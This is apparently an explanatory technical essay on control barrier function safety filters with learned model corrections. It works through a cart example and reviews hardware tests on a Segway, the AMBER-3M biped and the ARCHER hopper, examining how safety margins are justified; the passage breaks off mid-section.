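# Hardware experiments on control barrier function filters with learned models: what they show about safety

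## How a barrier filter works and what a learned model changes

A control barrier function filter is software that sits between a robot's main controller and its motors. The main controller, which may be a planner, a trained policy or a person with a joystick, proposes a command many times a second. If the command would keep the robot within a set of states the designer has declared safe, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that would. Engineers have used such filters on cars, quadrotors, Segways and walking robots.

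Barrier filters build on conditions that Mitio Nagumo worked out in the 1940s, under which a moving system never leaves a given region. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the development from there. Barrier certificates followed in the 2000s and served to prove a finished system safe. The present form dates from 2014 and computes safe commands while the robot moves. The filter needs equations of motion to predict where a command will take the robot, but the equations an engineer can write down (the nominal model) are only approximate. Battery voltage drops, floors slope, and payloads shift the balance. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to reduce the error with corrections learned from the robot's own data.

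### The safe set and the barrier condition

The designer expresses safety through a single function, h, of the robot's state, meaning its positions, angles and speeds. The function is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a simulated Segway, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use

h = ½ (θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − c·θ̇²)

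where θ is the pitch angle, θ̇ the speed of tipping, θ_e the angle at which the machine balances, θ_max the greatest permitted lean and c a weight. The states with h ≥ 0 fill an ellipse, so the further the Segway leans, the more slowly it may tip.

A safe set is forward invariant if every motion that starts in it stays in it, and in this literature "safe" means only that. A violation is a moment when the measured h is below zero, which need not be a crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes hardware tests in which h briefly went negative, a physical safety margin prevented a collision, and the filter brought h back above zero.

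To keep h from going negative, the filter enforces the barrier condition

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a function that is zero at zero and rises from there. Most often α(h) is just a constant times h, and the constant also goes by the name α. On the edge of the set the condition reduces to Nagumo's: h must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, and the more room there is the faster it may do so. Some earlier methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is stricter than safety needs, since it forbids a robot in the middle of an empty room to take one step towards a wall. The function h earns the name control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the condition.

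Suppose a cart must stay on one side of a line painted on the floor, which it could physically cross. Let h be its distance from the line, and let the command u be its velocity, positive when it moves away from the line. The nominal model is then ḣ = u, and with α = 1 per second the condition becomes u ≥ −h. The cart may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is two metres from the line, but only 10 cm/s when it is ten centimetres away. If it always approaches at the maximum allowed speed, it keeps slowing down and never reaches the line.

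For many robots, the command u produces an acceleration, so u does not appear in the rate of change of a distance. The usual remedy is to define a second function, h₁ = ḣ + γh, where γ is a positive constant, and to impose the barrier condition on h₁, whose rate of change does contain u. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this construction under the name high-order CBFs.

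### The quadratic program

For most robots the equations of motion have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f describes what the robot does if left alone and g how commands act on it. The predicted rate of change of h is then a constant plus a multiple of u, at any given state. So the filter can find its command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u ≥ −α(h)

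Here u_des is the desired command and ∇h is the gradient of h. Minimising a squared distance under a linear constraint is a quadratic program, which a small onboard computer can solve in real time. With one constraint and no motor limits, the solution has an explicit formula. The filter leaves the desired command unchanged if it already meets the constraint. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction needed to meet the constraint, in the direction that raises h fastest.

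For the cart, the filter's output is u = max(u_des, −h). If the operator holds the joystick at −1 m/s, straight at the wall, the filter does nothing until the cart is a metre away, then gradually slows it to a halt. This gradual intervention is part of the method's appeal. A filter that switches to an emergency manoeuvre only at the edge of the safe set intervenes less often, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can make the robot jerk back and forth when the main controller keeps pushing at the boundary.

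### Model error

If the floor slopes, so that the cart drifts towards the wall at 0.3 m/s whatever the operator does, the true motion is ḣ = u + d, with d = −0.3 m/s. The filter is still built on ḣ = u, so it still commands u = −h near the wall. The cart's motion is therefore ḣ = −h − 0.3, and it comes to rest at h = −0.30 m, which is 30 cm past the line.

The cart does at least come to rest at −0.30 m, where the filter commands 0.3 m/s away from the wall and exactly cancels the drift. Ames and colleagues stress that the condition still applies outside the safe set, so it pushes a robot back towards the set after noise or modelling error has carried it out. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, had already shown that a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State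 Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how much larger that set is. When α(h) is a constant times h, h can fall below zero by no more than a term for the size of the disturbance, divided by the constant. The cart is the simplest case, with a limit of 0.3 divided by 1.

A real robot's error is less tidy than a constant drift. The difference between its true motion and the nominal model's prediction is the residual, and it can depend both on the state and on the command. Taylor and colleagues showed in 2019 how it enters the barrier condition:

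true ḣ = predicted ḣ + b(x) + a(x)·u

The term b(x) is the error that does not depend on the command, and a(x)·u is the error in the command's effect. On the sloping floor, b is −0.3 and a is zero. If the motor also delivered only nine tenths of the commanded speed, a would be −0.1. The projected disturbance, δ, is the sum b(x) + a(x)·u at the command the robot actually applies. It includes only the part of the residual that changes h. A draught that pushes the cart parallel to the wall is also a residual, but it contributes nothing to δ, so the filter can ignore it.

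That makes δ an attractive thing to learn. Instead of a correction to every equation of motion, the estimator has to supply only b and a, which between them correct a single rate. The data are easy to come by as well: run the robot, compute h from the logged states, differentiate it numerically, and fit estimates b̂ and â to the gap between the measured rate and the predicted one. The filter then solves the same program with a corrected prediction:

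predicted ḣ + b̂(x) + â(x)·u ≥ −α(h)

Subtracting the estimates b̂ and â from the error leaves δ = (b − b̂) + (a − â)·u. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) use δ for the error both before and after learning, and relate it to a lower bound on h, a property they call projection-to-state safety. If |δ| never exceeds δ̄ and α is a constant, h stays above −δ̄/α.

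Suppose the cart's learned drift is −0.25 m/s. The filter now requires u − 0.25 ≥ −h, so the cart moves according to ḣ = −h − 0.05 and settles at h = −0.05 m. Learning has removed five sixths of the violation. If the learned drift were −0.35 m/s, an equal error in the other direction, the cart would stop 5 cm short of the line, on the safe side. Safety therefore depends on the worst error in the dangerous direction near the edge of the set, and the average prediction error, which most training minimises, is a poor guide to it.

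### The two usual estimators

A neural network is a chain of linear maps with simple nonlinear functions between them. Training adjusts the weights in these maps until the predictions match the data on average. The trained network then returns one number for each state, without an estimate of its error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways of adding an uncertainty estimate but still describes doing so reliably as a non-trivial problem.

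A Gaussian process returns a mean and a variance. It starts from a kernel, a formula for how strongly the residual at one state should resemble the residual at another, and combines it with the recorded data. Let Γ be the recorded residuals, K the matrix of kernel values among the recorded states, Σ the assumed noise, and k the kernel values between those states and a new state z. Then

mean = kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹Γ  and  variance = κ(z, z) − kᵀ(K + Σ)⁻¹k

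where κ is the kernel itself. The variance grows away from the data, which is useful: the filter can become more cautious where the robot has not yet been. But the recorded residuals Γ do not occur in the variance. Once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the error bar depends on where the robot took measurements and not at all on what it measured. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger by fitting a terrain profile across a gap in the data. With unsuitable kernel settings, the curve can be wrong and the band around it too narrow.

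### Margins and what supports them

The cart still violates the constraint by 5 cm. The obvious fix is a margin, which is any slack that makes the filter stricter than its model requires. If the filter enforces u − 0.25 ≥ −h + 0.05, the extra 0.05 m/s cancels the remaining error and the cart comes to rest at h = 0. Moving the painted line 5 cm towards the cart is another way to add this margin, and it gives the same inequality here because α is 1.

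The constant α itself does similar work. The cart settles at the remaining error divided by α, so doubling α halves every violation:

| What the filter contains | Resting point, α = 1 per second | Resting point, α = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | −0.30 m | −0.15 m |
| Learned drift of −0.25 m/s | −0.05 m | −0.025 m |
| Learned drift and a margin of 0.05 m/s | 0 | 0 |

With an imperfect model, α affects safety as well as how boldly the robot may approach the boundary, which is the role textbooks tend to present. Violations from experiments with different values of α are therefore not comparable. A larger α also means the motors must change speed faster. With the joystick at −1 m/s and the nominal filter, the cart approaches the wall at 1.3 m/s. At α = 1, the filter intervenes 1 m from the wall and initially changes the commanded speed at 1.3 m/s². At α = 2, it intervenes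 at 0.5 m and the initial rate is 2.6 m/s². Doubling α also doubles the jitter that sensor noise causes in the command.

The source of the 0.05 margin doesn't change the filter's arithmetic, but it does determine how reliable the margin will be on the next run.

The limit on the remaining error could be a verified bound, which follows from stated assumptions and uses constants that someone established for this robot beforehand. Suppose an engineer has measured the drift every 10 cm along the floor, to within 0.02 m/s, and has surveyed the slope well enough to know that the drift changes by at most 0.6 m/s per metre. No point is more than 5 cm from a measurement, so an estimate that copies the nearest measurement is off by at most 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.05 m/s. This bound holds only if the 0.6, called the Lipschitz constant of the drift, is a correct limit. *Neural Barriers* (2026) derives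 a similar interval for a residual learned by a neural network, and finds that a large Lipschitz constant makes the controller overly conservative. An engineer can survey the slope of a floor, but it is much harder to say how one would establish the constant for the air around a quadrotor or the friction in a gearbox before the robot flies or walks.

The same 0.05 could be an estimated bound, which a statistical method computes from data under assumptions that nobody checked on the robot. Conformal prediction, which sets the limit from the errors on earlier data, gives an estimated bound when nobody has checked that the new data resemble the old. With a Gaussian process, the engineer might double a reported standard deviation of 0.025 m/s. Theorems specify what the multiplier should be, but they require a limit on the unknown function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function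 is relative to the kernel. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), that limit cannot currently be derived from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved and notes that users have fallen back on a constant multiple of the standard deviation. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (May 2026) still called it a severe obstacle to using such bounds in practice.

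*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested a customary multiplier, 2, on 100 randomly generated functions whose norm was known, and a significant proportion of them left the band. That work concerns the safe tuning of controller settings, and its functions were synthetic, but filters with Gaussian processes use the same band.

The 0.05 could also be a tuned margin. In that case, the operator would have tried no margin, seen the cart cross the line, then tried 0.02 and 0.05 and stopped there. Kolathaya and Ames described in 2018 how small sensing errors had carried vehicles over the edges of narrow lanes and how delays had caused collisions between flying robots. The standard workaround was to add a buffer, but no published method gave its size. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) later strengthened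 the filter through a constant ε₀. In its worked example, the disturbance has an amplitude of 3 and the guaranteed floor is h ≥ −ε₀ × 3²/4, which is −2.25 for ε₀ = 1 and −0.225 for ε₀ = 0.1. The smaller constant also pushes the system deeper into the safe set and hurts its performance. The formula gives the floor for each ε₀, but the designer still has to choose the constant, and the guarantee depends on the disturbance staying within the assumed amplitude of 3.

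Last, the 0.05 could be an after-the-fact bound. After the cart's run, someone checks the log, finds that the learned drift was never off by more than 0.05 m/s, and concludes that h could not have fallen below −0.05 m. Taylor and colleagues did this kind of analysis in 2020. They ran a Segway, computed δ along the recorded trajectory, and used the worst value to set a lower bound on h. The bound is a sound measure of how much learning helped on that run, but it does not guarantee anything about the next one. They leave methods for estimating the worst δ from data to future work.

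In all four cases the cart rolls up to the line and stops, and the logs are identical. If the slope steepens and the drift becomes −0.4 m/s, all four carts overrun by 10 cm. Only the engineer with the verified bound can identify the assumption that broke, and could have checked it before the run. Readers can therefore learn very little from a successful demonstration about what kind of support its margin had, and need to read how the researchers chose the number.

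### What else has to hold

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee holds only if h is a valid barrier function under the robot's actual motor limits. If the cart's motor can manage only 0.2 m/s, no command will hold it at the line against a drift of 0.3 m/s. The problem is subtler for robots that accelerate and brake, because the standard construction for position limits doesn't account for how hard they can brake. Wang and colleagues applied this construction to a model car on a race track and compared the result with a numerical calculation of the largest set of states from which the car could stay on the track. The construction labelled many unsafe states as safe. When Taylor and colleagues introduced their learned correction in 2019, they assumed that an h valid for the nominal model is also valid for the real machine, which is reasonable as long as the real machine has the same control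 authority.

The quadratic program must also have a solution at every step, and a learned term can make it unsolvable. For example, with a learned drift of −0.25 and a motor limit of 0.2, the constraint at the line requires a command the motor cannot give.

The filter acts on estimates of the state, so errors in those estimates also affect safety. If the sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 5 cm, the cart stops 5 cm past the line even on a level floor, and raising α does not correct this. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on making barrier functions robust to this kind of error. Safety also depends on the motors carrying out the command exactly. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that with bounded disturbances on the input, a controller may keep only an enlarged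 version of the safe set invariant.

Finally, the theory treats time as continuous, while a computer holds each command until the next update. Wang and colleagues note that safety between updates needs separate attention on such systems. If the driftless cart's filter updates every T seconds, one step changes h to (1 − αT)h, so the cart crosses the line if αT exceeds 1. The filter therefore needs at least one update per second at α = 1 and twenty at α = 20. An engineer who raises α to shrink a violation also needs a faster loop.

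## Segway experiments that learn between runs

Learning b and a directly from a robot's logs was first tested on hardware at the California Institute of Technology, on a two-wheeled Segway. Ames and colleagues had already run a barrier filter without learning on a Ninebot Segway, keeping only its chassis and motors. The filter had to keep the pitch within π/12 radians (15 degrees) of zero. When somebody kicked the machine, it stayed up with the filter and fell over without it. Solving the quadratic program took 0.4 ms on average, so computing time was no obstacle. Learning was meant to help with a separate problem, the accuracy of the equations of motion.

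*Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) had used the same kind of learning to balance a simulated Segway rather than to keep it inside a safe set. Its conclusion named barrier functions as a next step. Earlier work that combined learning with barrier functions used Gaussian processes and modelled the robot's full state, although a filter needs only the correction to one rate, ḣ.

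### The learning loop

Taylor and colleagues took that step in 2019 with an algorithm they named Dataset Aggregation for Control Barrier Functions, or DaCBarF. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Start the robot from a sampled initial state and run the current filter for a fixed time, logging states and commands.
2. Compute h at each logged state and differentiate the result numerically, which gives a measured ḣ.
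3. Add these data to the data from all earlier episodes.
4. Fit two neural networks, b̂(x) and â(x), to the whole collection, so that the nominal prediction plus b̂ + â·u comes as close as possible to the measured ḣ on average.
5. Build a new filter on the corrected prediction.
6. Blend the new filter's command with the original filter's, and run the blend in the next episode.

The blend in the last step is

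u = (1 − w)·u_nominal + w·u_learned

where w is a trust weight between 0 and 1 that may rise from one episode to the next but never fall. The designer chooses the weights by judgement. Step 4 also needs commands varied enough to tell b and a apart, a condition that the Segway's data met according to Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*.

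DaCBarF retrains its networks between runs, although fitting them once to a large batch of data would be simpler. Ordinary regression assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution, but each state in a robot's log depends on the one before, and a new filter takes the robot to states the old one never visited. The networks have no data on those states, so their errors may be larger, which can push the robot even further from the data. Taylor and colleagues adapted their method from DAgger, a 2010 algorithm that keeps retraining a controller on data gathered while that controller is running. Unlike DAgger, which trains the controller to copy an expert's commands, DaCBarF has no expert. It learns only the correction to ḣ, and the quadratic program still chooses the command.

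The trust weight limits how fast the robot's behaviour can change between episodes. In the cart example from the previous section, with α = 1, the cart came to rest at −0.30 m under the nominal filter and at −0.05 m under the learned filter. Because ḣ depends linearly on the command, a blend with w = 0.5 brings the cart to rest halfway between, at −0.175 m. A low weight therefore limits the damage a bad network can do, but it also keeps most of the nominal model's error. The method does not tie the weight to the networks' accuracy.

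### The assumption about the barrier

The method corrects the predicted ḣ but does not change h, so it must assume that a barrier valid for the nominal model is also valid for the real machine. This means that h must have the same relative degree on both, so that the command first appears after differentiating h the same number of times.

For the limit they used on hardware, the assumption is easy to check. That limit concerned only the speed of tipping, θ̇:

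h = ½ (1 − c·θ̇²), so ḣ = −c·θ̇·θ̈

When θ̇ is zero, ḣ is also zero, and the barrier condition holds because h is positive. At any other speed, the motors can change θ̈, so some command satisfies the condition on both the model and the machine. The formal assumption allows commands of any size, but the Segway's command was a percentage of its battery voltage and could not exceed 100%. In the published version of the paper, Taylor and colleagues listed tests on more complex hardware as future work, partly to assess whether their assumptions held.

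### Simulation and hardware compared

The 2019 paper has one simulated experiment and one on the physical Segway. They differ in almost every respect that matters for judging the algorithm:

| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Pitch angle and pitch rate together, an ellipse | Pitch rate only |
| Model error | Mass and electrical parameters off by up to 15% | Whatever separated the model from the machine |
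| Episodes | 10, from varied starting states | 3, all following one velocity profile |
| Filter while collecting data | Blend with a growing learned share | Nominal filter only |
| Each network | One hidden layer of 200 nodes | Two hidden layers of 50 nodes |
| Trust weight | Rising linearly over the episodes | 1 at once |
| Nominal filter | h fell below zero twice | h fell below zero 3 seconds in |
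| Learned filter | h stayed above zero | h stayed above zero |

In the simulation, Taylor and colleagues changed the Segway's parameters without updating the filter's model. The Segway left the ellipse under the nominal filter but stayed inside it under the learned filter after ten rounds of collecting data, refitting and blending.

The hardware experiment went through the learning loop only once. The researchers chose a velocity profile that made the nominal filter violate its limit, recorded three runs without any learned term, fitted the networks, and then gave the learned filter full trust at once so that the change in behaviour would be noticeable. This is close to the single-batch regression that DaCBarF was meant to improve on. The test shows that networks trained on real, numerically differentiated data can correct a barrier filter well enough to remove a violation. It does not show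 whether repeated refitting copes with unfamiliar states, or whether raising the trust weight gradually prevents problems during learning, because the physical Segway never ran a partly trained filter.

The limit was mild, since a Segway could lean over slowly until it lay on the floor without ever exceeding a limit on pitch rate. The main controller, which Taylor and colleagues had tuned by hand, was meant to keep the machine upright. The violation was also small. They give no figure for it, but they plot h on an axis that ends at −0.1, where the pitch rate would be √1.2, or about 1.10, times its limit. If the whole curve is on the plot, the Segway tipped at most 10% faster than allowed.

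Finally, the result compares only one run with the nominal filter and one with the learned filter. Two runs with the same filter might also have differed, because of a drained battery or a slightly different start, and the paper gives no measure of that variation. The learned filter also treated b̂ and â as exact, with no margin for error, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that any error remaining in them degrades safety. Their next paper examined how far safety can degrade.

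### Projection-to-state safety

The 2020 letter by Taylor and colleagues answers that question with a short argument. The filter guarantees that the predicted rate of change is at least −α·h. The true rate is the prediction plus the projected disturbance δ. If |δ| never exceeds some number δ̄, then

ḣ ≥ −α·h − δ̄

Now suppose h has dropped to −δ̄/α. The right-hand side is then exactly zero, so h cannot drop any further. Below that value the right-hand side is positive, and h must rise. The robot may leave the safe set, but it cannot leave the larger set

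C_δ = { states where h + δ̄/α ≥ 0 }

and the worst possible violation is δ̄/α. The letter prints the threshold as α⁻¹(δ̄), without its minus sign, but the argument needs the sign. A system is projection-to-state safe if such an enlarged set is forward invariant and grows with the size of δ.

"Projection" here means reducing the robot's full state to fewer variables. The letter's definitions allow many reductions, but the Segway tests reduce the four state variables (position, velocity, pitch and pitch rate) to a single number, h, which is positive when the state is safe.

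This is closely related to the input-to-state safety that Kolathaya and Ames defined two years earlier. Their definition uses the full magnitude of a disturbance added to the command. Here, δ includes only the component of the disturbance that changes h, so the resulting set can be smaller.

The same theorem covers filters with and without learning, where δ is the error of whichever prediction the filter uses. The theorem assumes that some controller can still satisfy the barrier condition when the condition includes b̂ and â. Under this assumption, halving the largest prediction error halves the deepest possible violation.

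The floor −δ̄/α is often far below anything the robot does. Solving the inequality gives

h(t) ≥ −δ̄/α + (h(0) + δ̄/α)·e^(−αt)

so h approaches the floor gradually, and gets close to it only if the disturbance stays near its worst value for several multiples of 1/α. Take the cart at the line with α = 1 per second and an error of 0.3 m/s that lasts a tenth of a second. The cart overruns by about 3 cm, but the floor computed from δ̄ is still 30 cm past the line.

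### The second hardware test

In the new experiment, the Segway had to follow a set pattern of pitch angles that made it tip quickly. The earlier limit applied only to pitch rate, while the new one was an ellipse in pitch and pitch rate, which the Segway would have left without a filter. Taylor and colleagues ran a sequence of episodes with the nominal filter, trained four-layer networks on the data, and then ran the Segway once more with the learned filter.

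From this last run they computed δ twice, against the nominal prediction and against the one corrected by the networks. The largest value, δ̄, was smaller for the corrected prediction, so the lower bound on h was higher, and the recorded h stayed above it. The letter plots these results but does not state α or either value of δ̄.

A simulated test in the same letter gave the same result for a harder kind of barrier. The Segway had to stay within one metre of its starting point, and h had no formula, so the software computed it at every step by predicting where a backup controller would take the Segway. The networks need no formula for h because they learn only the correction to ḣ. The simulation included input delay, sensor noise and state estimation.

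Both floors in the hardware test come from the same run, so they are not a before-and-after comparison like the one in 2019. The "without learning" value is the error the nominal model would have made along the path taken under the learned filter. This makes no difference for the cart, because its drift is the same everywhere. On a Segway, the nominal filter would have applied different torques and led to different states, so its largest δ could have been higher or lower. The theorem doesn't strictly support the lower floor either, since the filter that was running enforced the corrected condition, not the nominal one. The test does show that, along that run, the largest error in the predicted ḣ was smaller with the networks than with the nominal model alone.

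The lower bound −δ̄/α was also calculated after the fact. Taylor and colleagues took δ̄ from the same trajectory whose h they then compared with the bound. As long as the filter met its own condition throughout, h could not have fallen below the bound except through errors in the numerical differentiation, so the agreement confirms only the arithmetic. A predictive test would take δ̄ from earlier episodes and check whether δ exceeded it in a later run. Even then, the earlier δ̄ might not hold for a new filter, because δ contains the term (a − â)·u. Changing the filter changes its commands u, and therefore δ, even if the robot and the ground stay the same.

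The elliptical limit raises a further difficulty. The enlarged set is invariant only if the filter can satisfy the barrier condition everywhere in it, including the part outside the original safe set. The letter does not print the ellipse's formula, but if it was the one from the 2019 simulation, then

ḣ = −θ̇·((θ − θ_e) + c·θ̈)

which is zero whenever θ̇ is zero. Suppose the Segway has leaned past θ_max and stopped there for an instant. Now h is negative and the condition demands a positive ḣ, which no torque can produce at that instant. The pitch-rate limit of 2019 doesn't have this problem, since a Segway that violates it is by definition tipping.

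Taylor and colleagues call their lower bounds conservative because the bounds use the worst δ along the whole trajectory. They note that a controller that reduced this worst value would give a stronger guarantee. Subtracting δ̄ inside the constraint would keep the original set safe, but Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues point out that δ varies in size and possibly in sign along a run, so a constant allowance can be far too cautious.

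The letter proposes future work on controllers that reduce the worst projected disturbance and on methods for quantifying that disturbance. Computing the floor before the robot moves requires such methods.

Later that year, *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues, 2020) proposed one such method. It bounds the model error near each recorded point using a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the error can change between states. The controller then picks a command that is safe for every model error consistent with all the points. If the constants are correct, this gives a bound that holds before the run. But the method does not estimate the constants, account for measurement noise or limit the command, and the paper demonstrated it on a simulated pendulum.

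The 2020 theorem is still useful without such a bound, because it gives the network accuracy needed to keep a violation tolerable. For the pitch-rate limit in the first hardware test, if h never falls below −δ̄/α, the pitch rate never exceeds √(1 + 2δ̄/α) times its limit. Keeping the excess within 5% therefore requires δ̄/α to be at most about 0.051. At α = 1 per second, this means the corrected prediction of ḣ must never be wrong by more than about 0.051 per second. The training in the 2019 simulation minimised the mean absolute error, which does not limit the largest error.

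## Walking and hopping robots with learned corrections

The Segway's logged commands varied enough to separate the two parts of the model error, b and a. A walking robot's logged commands usually do not, because a biped falls over and may break if its torques depart far from their usual values. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore changed what the network learns when they applied the method to AMBER-3M, a 22 kg biped that is 137 cm tall.

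### A stone that shrinks

AMBER-3M walks in a vertical plane on two legs with knees and pointed feet. Four motors drive its hips and knees. No motor acts where the standing foot touches the ground, so the robot tips over around that foot during each step and must catch itself with the other. On stepping stones, the other foot must also land on a stone.

A foothold matters only at the moment of landing, whereas a barrier filter needs a condition it can enforce all the time. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues use a virtual stone, a range of permitted foot positions that starts wide and narrows to the width of the target as the foot comes down. Two barriers confine the swinging foot to it:

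h_short = R(τ) − (O − F)  and  h_over = R(τ) + (O − F)

O and F are the horizontal positions of the stone's centre and the foot, and R is half the current width of the virtual stone. h_short is negative if the foot is more than R short of the centre, and h_over is negative if it is more than R beyond the centre. τ increases from 0 to 1 as the hips move forward over the standing foot, so the stone narrows more slowly if the robot slows down.

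The shrinking foothold comes from *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Grandia, Taylor and colleagues, 2020), which used it without learning on the quadruped ANYmal. Grandia and colleagues call that test the first successful use of barrier functions on a physical legged robot. They suspected that a failure to look ahead had kept earlier stepping controllers of this kind in simulation, so they put the foothold constraint into both a planner and the fast controller that tracks its plan. AMBER-3M had no such planner. Its filter corrected a simple controller that followed a reference gait, so the experiment also tests how far a better model can make up for not looking ahead.

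Torque changes the foot's acceleration, not its position, so each barrier needs the two-stage construction with a second constant, γ. The projected disturbance δ is then an error in predicted acceleration, and the worst possible violation is δ̄/(αγ), compared with δ̄/α for the Segway.

### Learning the sum

The cart from the first section shows why b and a are hard to separate. Suppose its filter always holds it at the limit, u = −h. Half a metre from the line, the log contains only one command, −0.5 m/s. If the measured ḣ is 0.3 m/s lower than predicted, the cause could be drift alone (b = −0.3, a = 0) or a mixture of drift and motor error (b = −0.2, a = 0.2). Both fit the data perfectly, but for a command of zero they predict errors of −0.3 and −0.2 m/s. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem on real robots, where the fit has a low training error but the controller built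 on it performs poorly.

Their method, projected disturbance learning, fits only the sum. After each episode they train a single network, δ̂(x), on the gap between the measured ḣ and the nominal prediction. The next filter enforces

predicted ḣ + δ̂(x) ≥ −α(h)

The network takes only the state as input. It can shift the constraint, but it cannot correct errors in the modeled strength of a torque's effect.

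The network also goes out of date as soon as a filter uses it, because the new commands change δ. The method therefore repeats a cycle of running the new filter, measuring the gap again, and refitting the network. Each episode uses only the latest data, since older logs come from a different controller and so reflect a different δ.

Suppose the cart is at the line, drifting at −0.3 m/s, with a motor that delivers half the commanded speed. The nominal filter commands zero and the cart crosses at 0.3 m/s, so the first fit gives δ̂ = −0.3. The next filter commands +0.3, but the motor supplies only 0.15, so the cart still crosses at 0.15 m/s. The gap between actual and commanded velocity is now −0.45, so the third filter commands +0.45 and the cart crosses at 0.075 m/s, as each episode halves the remaining error.

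With a motor 2.2 times as strong as the model assumes, each refit in the same procedure overshoots by more than the last. The cart's speed at the line goes from 0.3 m/s towards the wall to 0.36 m/s away from it, then 0.43 m/s towards it. For the cart, the updates converge only if the motor's true effect has the same sign as the modelled effect and is less than twice as large. The earlier Segway algorithm had a trust weight to damp such swings, but this method does not. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues leave the analysis of convergence to future work.

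### What happened on AMBER-3M

In simulation, they multiplied the rotational inertia of every limb by ten without changing the masses or updating the filter's model. The target stones were 4 cm wide. They first had to find an arrangement of stones that the robot could cross, because step length affects balance, and on some arrangements it would fall even if every foot landed perfectly. Under the nominal filter, the foot landed up to 2.0 cm outside the target, so the robot missed the stone and fell. After three episodes, the largest violation was 0.3 cm, or 15% of the original.

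Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues also simulated a filter with no learned term and a constant margin δ̄ in both barriers. It kept the foot within its limits, but the robot walked badly, with harsh foot strikes and an over-bent torso. A constant margin is particularly restrictive here because the two barriers limit the foot from opposite sides, so tightening both shrinks the range of permitted foot accelerations even when the model is accurate. If the range vanishes, the quadratic program has no solution. A learned δ̂ could cause the same failure, but they assumed it would not and did not encounter it in simulation or on the robot.

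On the physical AMBER-3M, the model error came from heavy joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. The controller's target stones were 8 cm wide. The largest violation was 9.2 cm with the nominal filter and 1.9 cm after two episodes of learning. The paper reports results for the constant-margin filter only in simulation, so the hardware result compares learning only with a filter that has no protection against model error. It does not show whether learning beats a well-chosen margin on the real machine. The paper also gives only the largest violation for each filter, without the spread over repeated runs.

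Photographs from the second episode show the robot crossing stones wider than those modelled in the controller. The researchers made the physical stones 10 cm wide, adding 1 cm on each side, to allow for the remaining uncertainty. This margin was smaller than the largest violation of 1.9 cm. If that violation occurred at footfall, the foot landed 5.9 cm from the stone's centre, 0.9 cm beyond its edge.

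The reported crossing and the reported barrier violation can both be correct, because a foot that lags in mid-swing while the virtual stone narrows makes h_short negative but may still catch up before landing. The model also treats the foot as a point, whereas a real foot has some width and might have held on the edge. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues report that the nominal filter's 2.0 cm violation in simulation occurred at foot placement, but they do not state, in the text or in the caption to the plotted barriers, when in the step either hardware violation occurred. Without the value of h at each footfall, readers cannot tell whether the foot landed within the physical stones' extra centimetre or outside it.

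That extra centimetre is a tuned margin. No calculation links it to the network's error, and the recorded violations alone would not be enough for one. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues treat the 7.3 cm improvement as a measure of how much learning reduced the largest projected disturbance. But a step may end long before h gets near its lower bound. If α and γ were both 10 per second, for example, a violation of 1.9 cm would imply an acceleration error of at least 1.9 m/s² at some point, and the true error could briefly have been much larger.

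### A hopper that looks ahead

The correction for AMBER-3M was learned from the robot's errors on hardware. In *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024) instead trained a correction entirely in simulation for ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that steers with three flywheels.

Describing ARCHER fully takes 16 numbers, but its filter uses a model as simple as the cart's, a point on the floor whose velocity follows the command exactly. The barrier h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A separate tracking controller tries to reach the filtered velocity by choosing the robot's orientation for its next landing. The robot cannot change its horizontal velocity between landings, so it responds late, and a filter that ignores this delay can let it hit an obstacle. The learned term has to account for the resulting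 tracking error.

The predictive barrier adds a tightening term s(x) to the usual condition:

predicted ḣ ≥ −α·h + s(x)

The ideal s(x) is the smallest nonnegative number for which the full robot, starting from its present state, satisfies ḣ ≥ −α_x·h at every later moment, where α_x is a chosen constant. The paper writes the margin s(x) as δ, a symbol that denotes an error in Taylor and colleagues' theorem on projection-to-state safety.

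Compton and colleagues computed the term in two ways. The optimised filter simulates the robot forward from its current state, finds the worst shortfall in the barrier condition over a fixed horizon, and raises s in proportion. If the condition holds with a margin, the filter lowers s. Repeating this until s settles takes too long for a moving robot, so the filter makes one adjustment and then simulates again from the new state.

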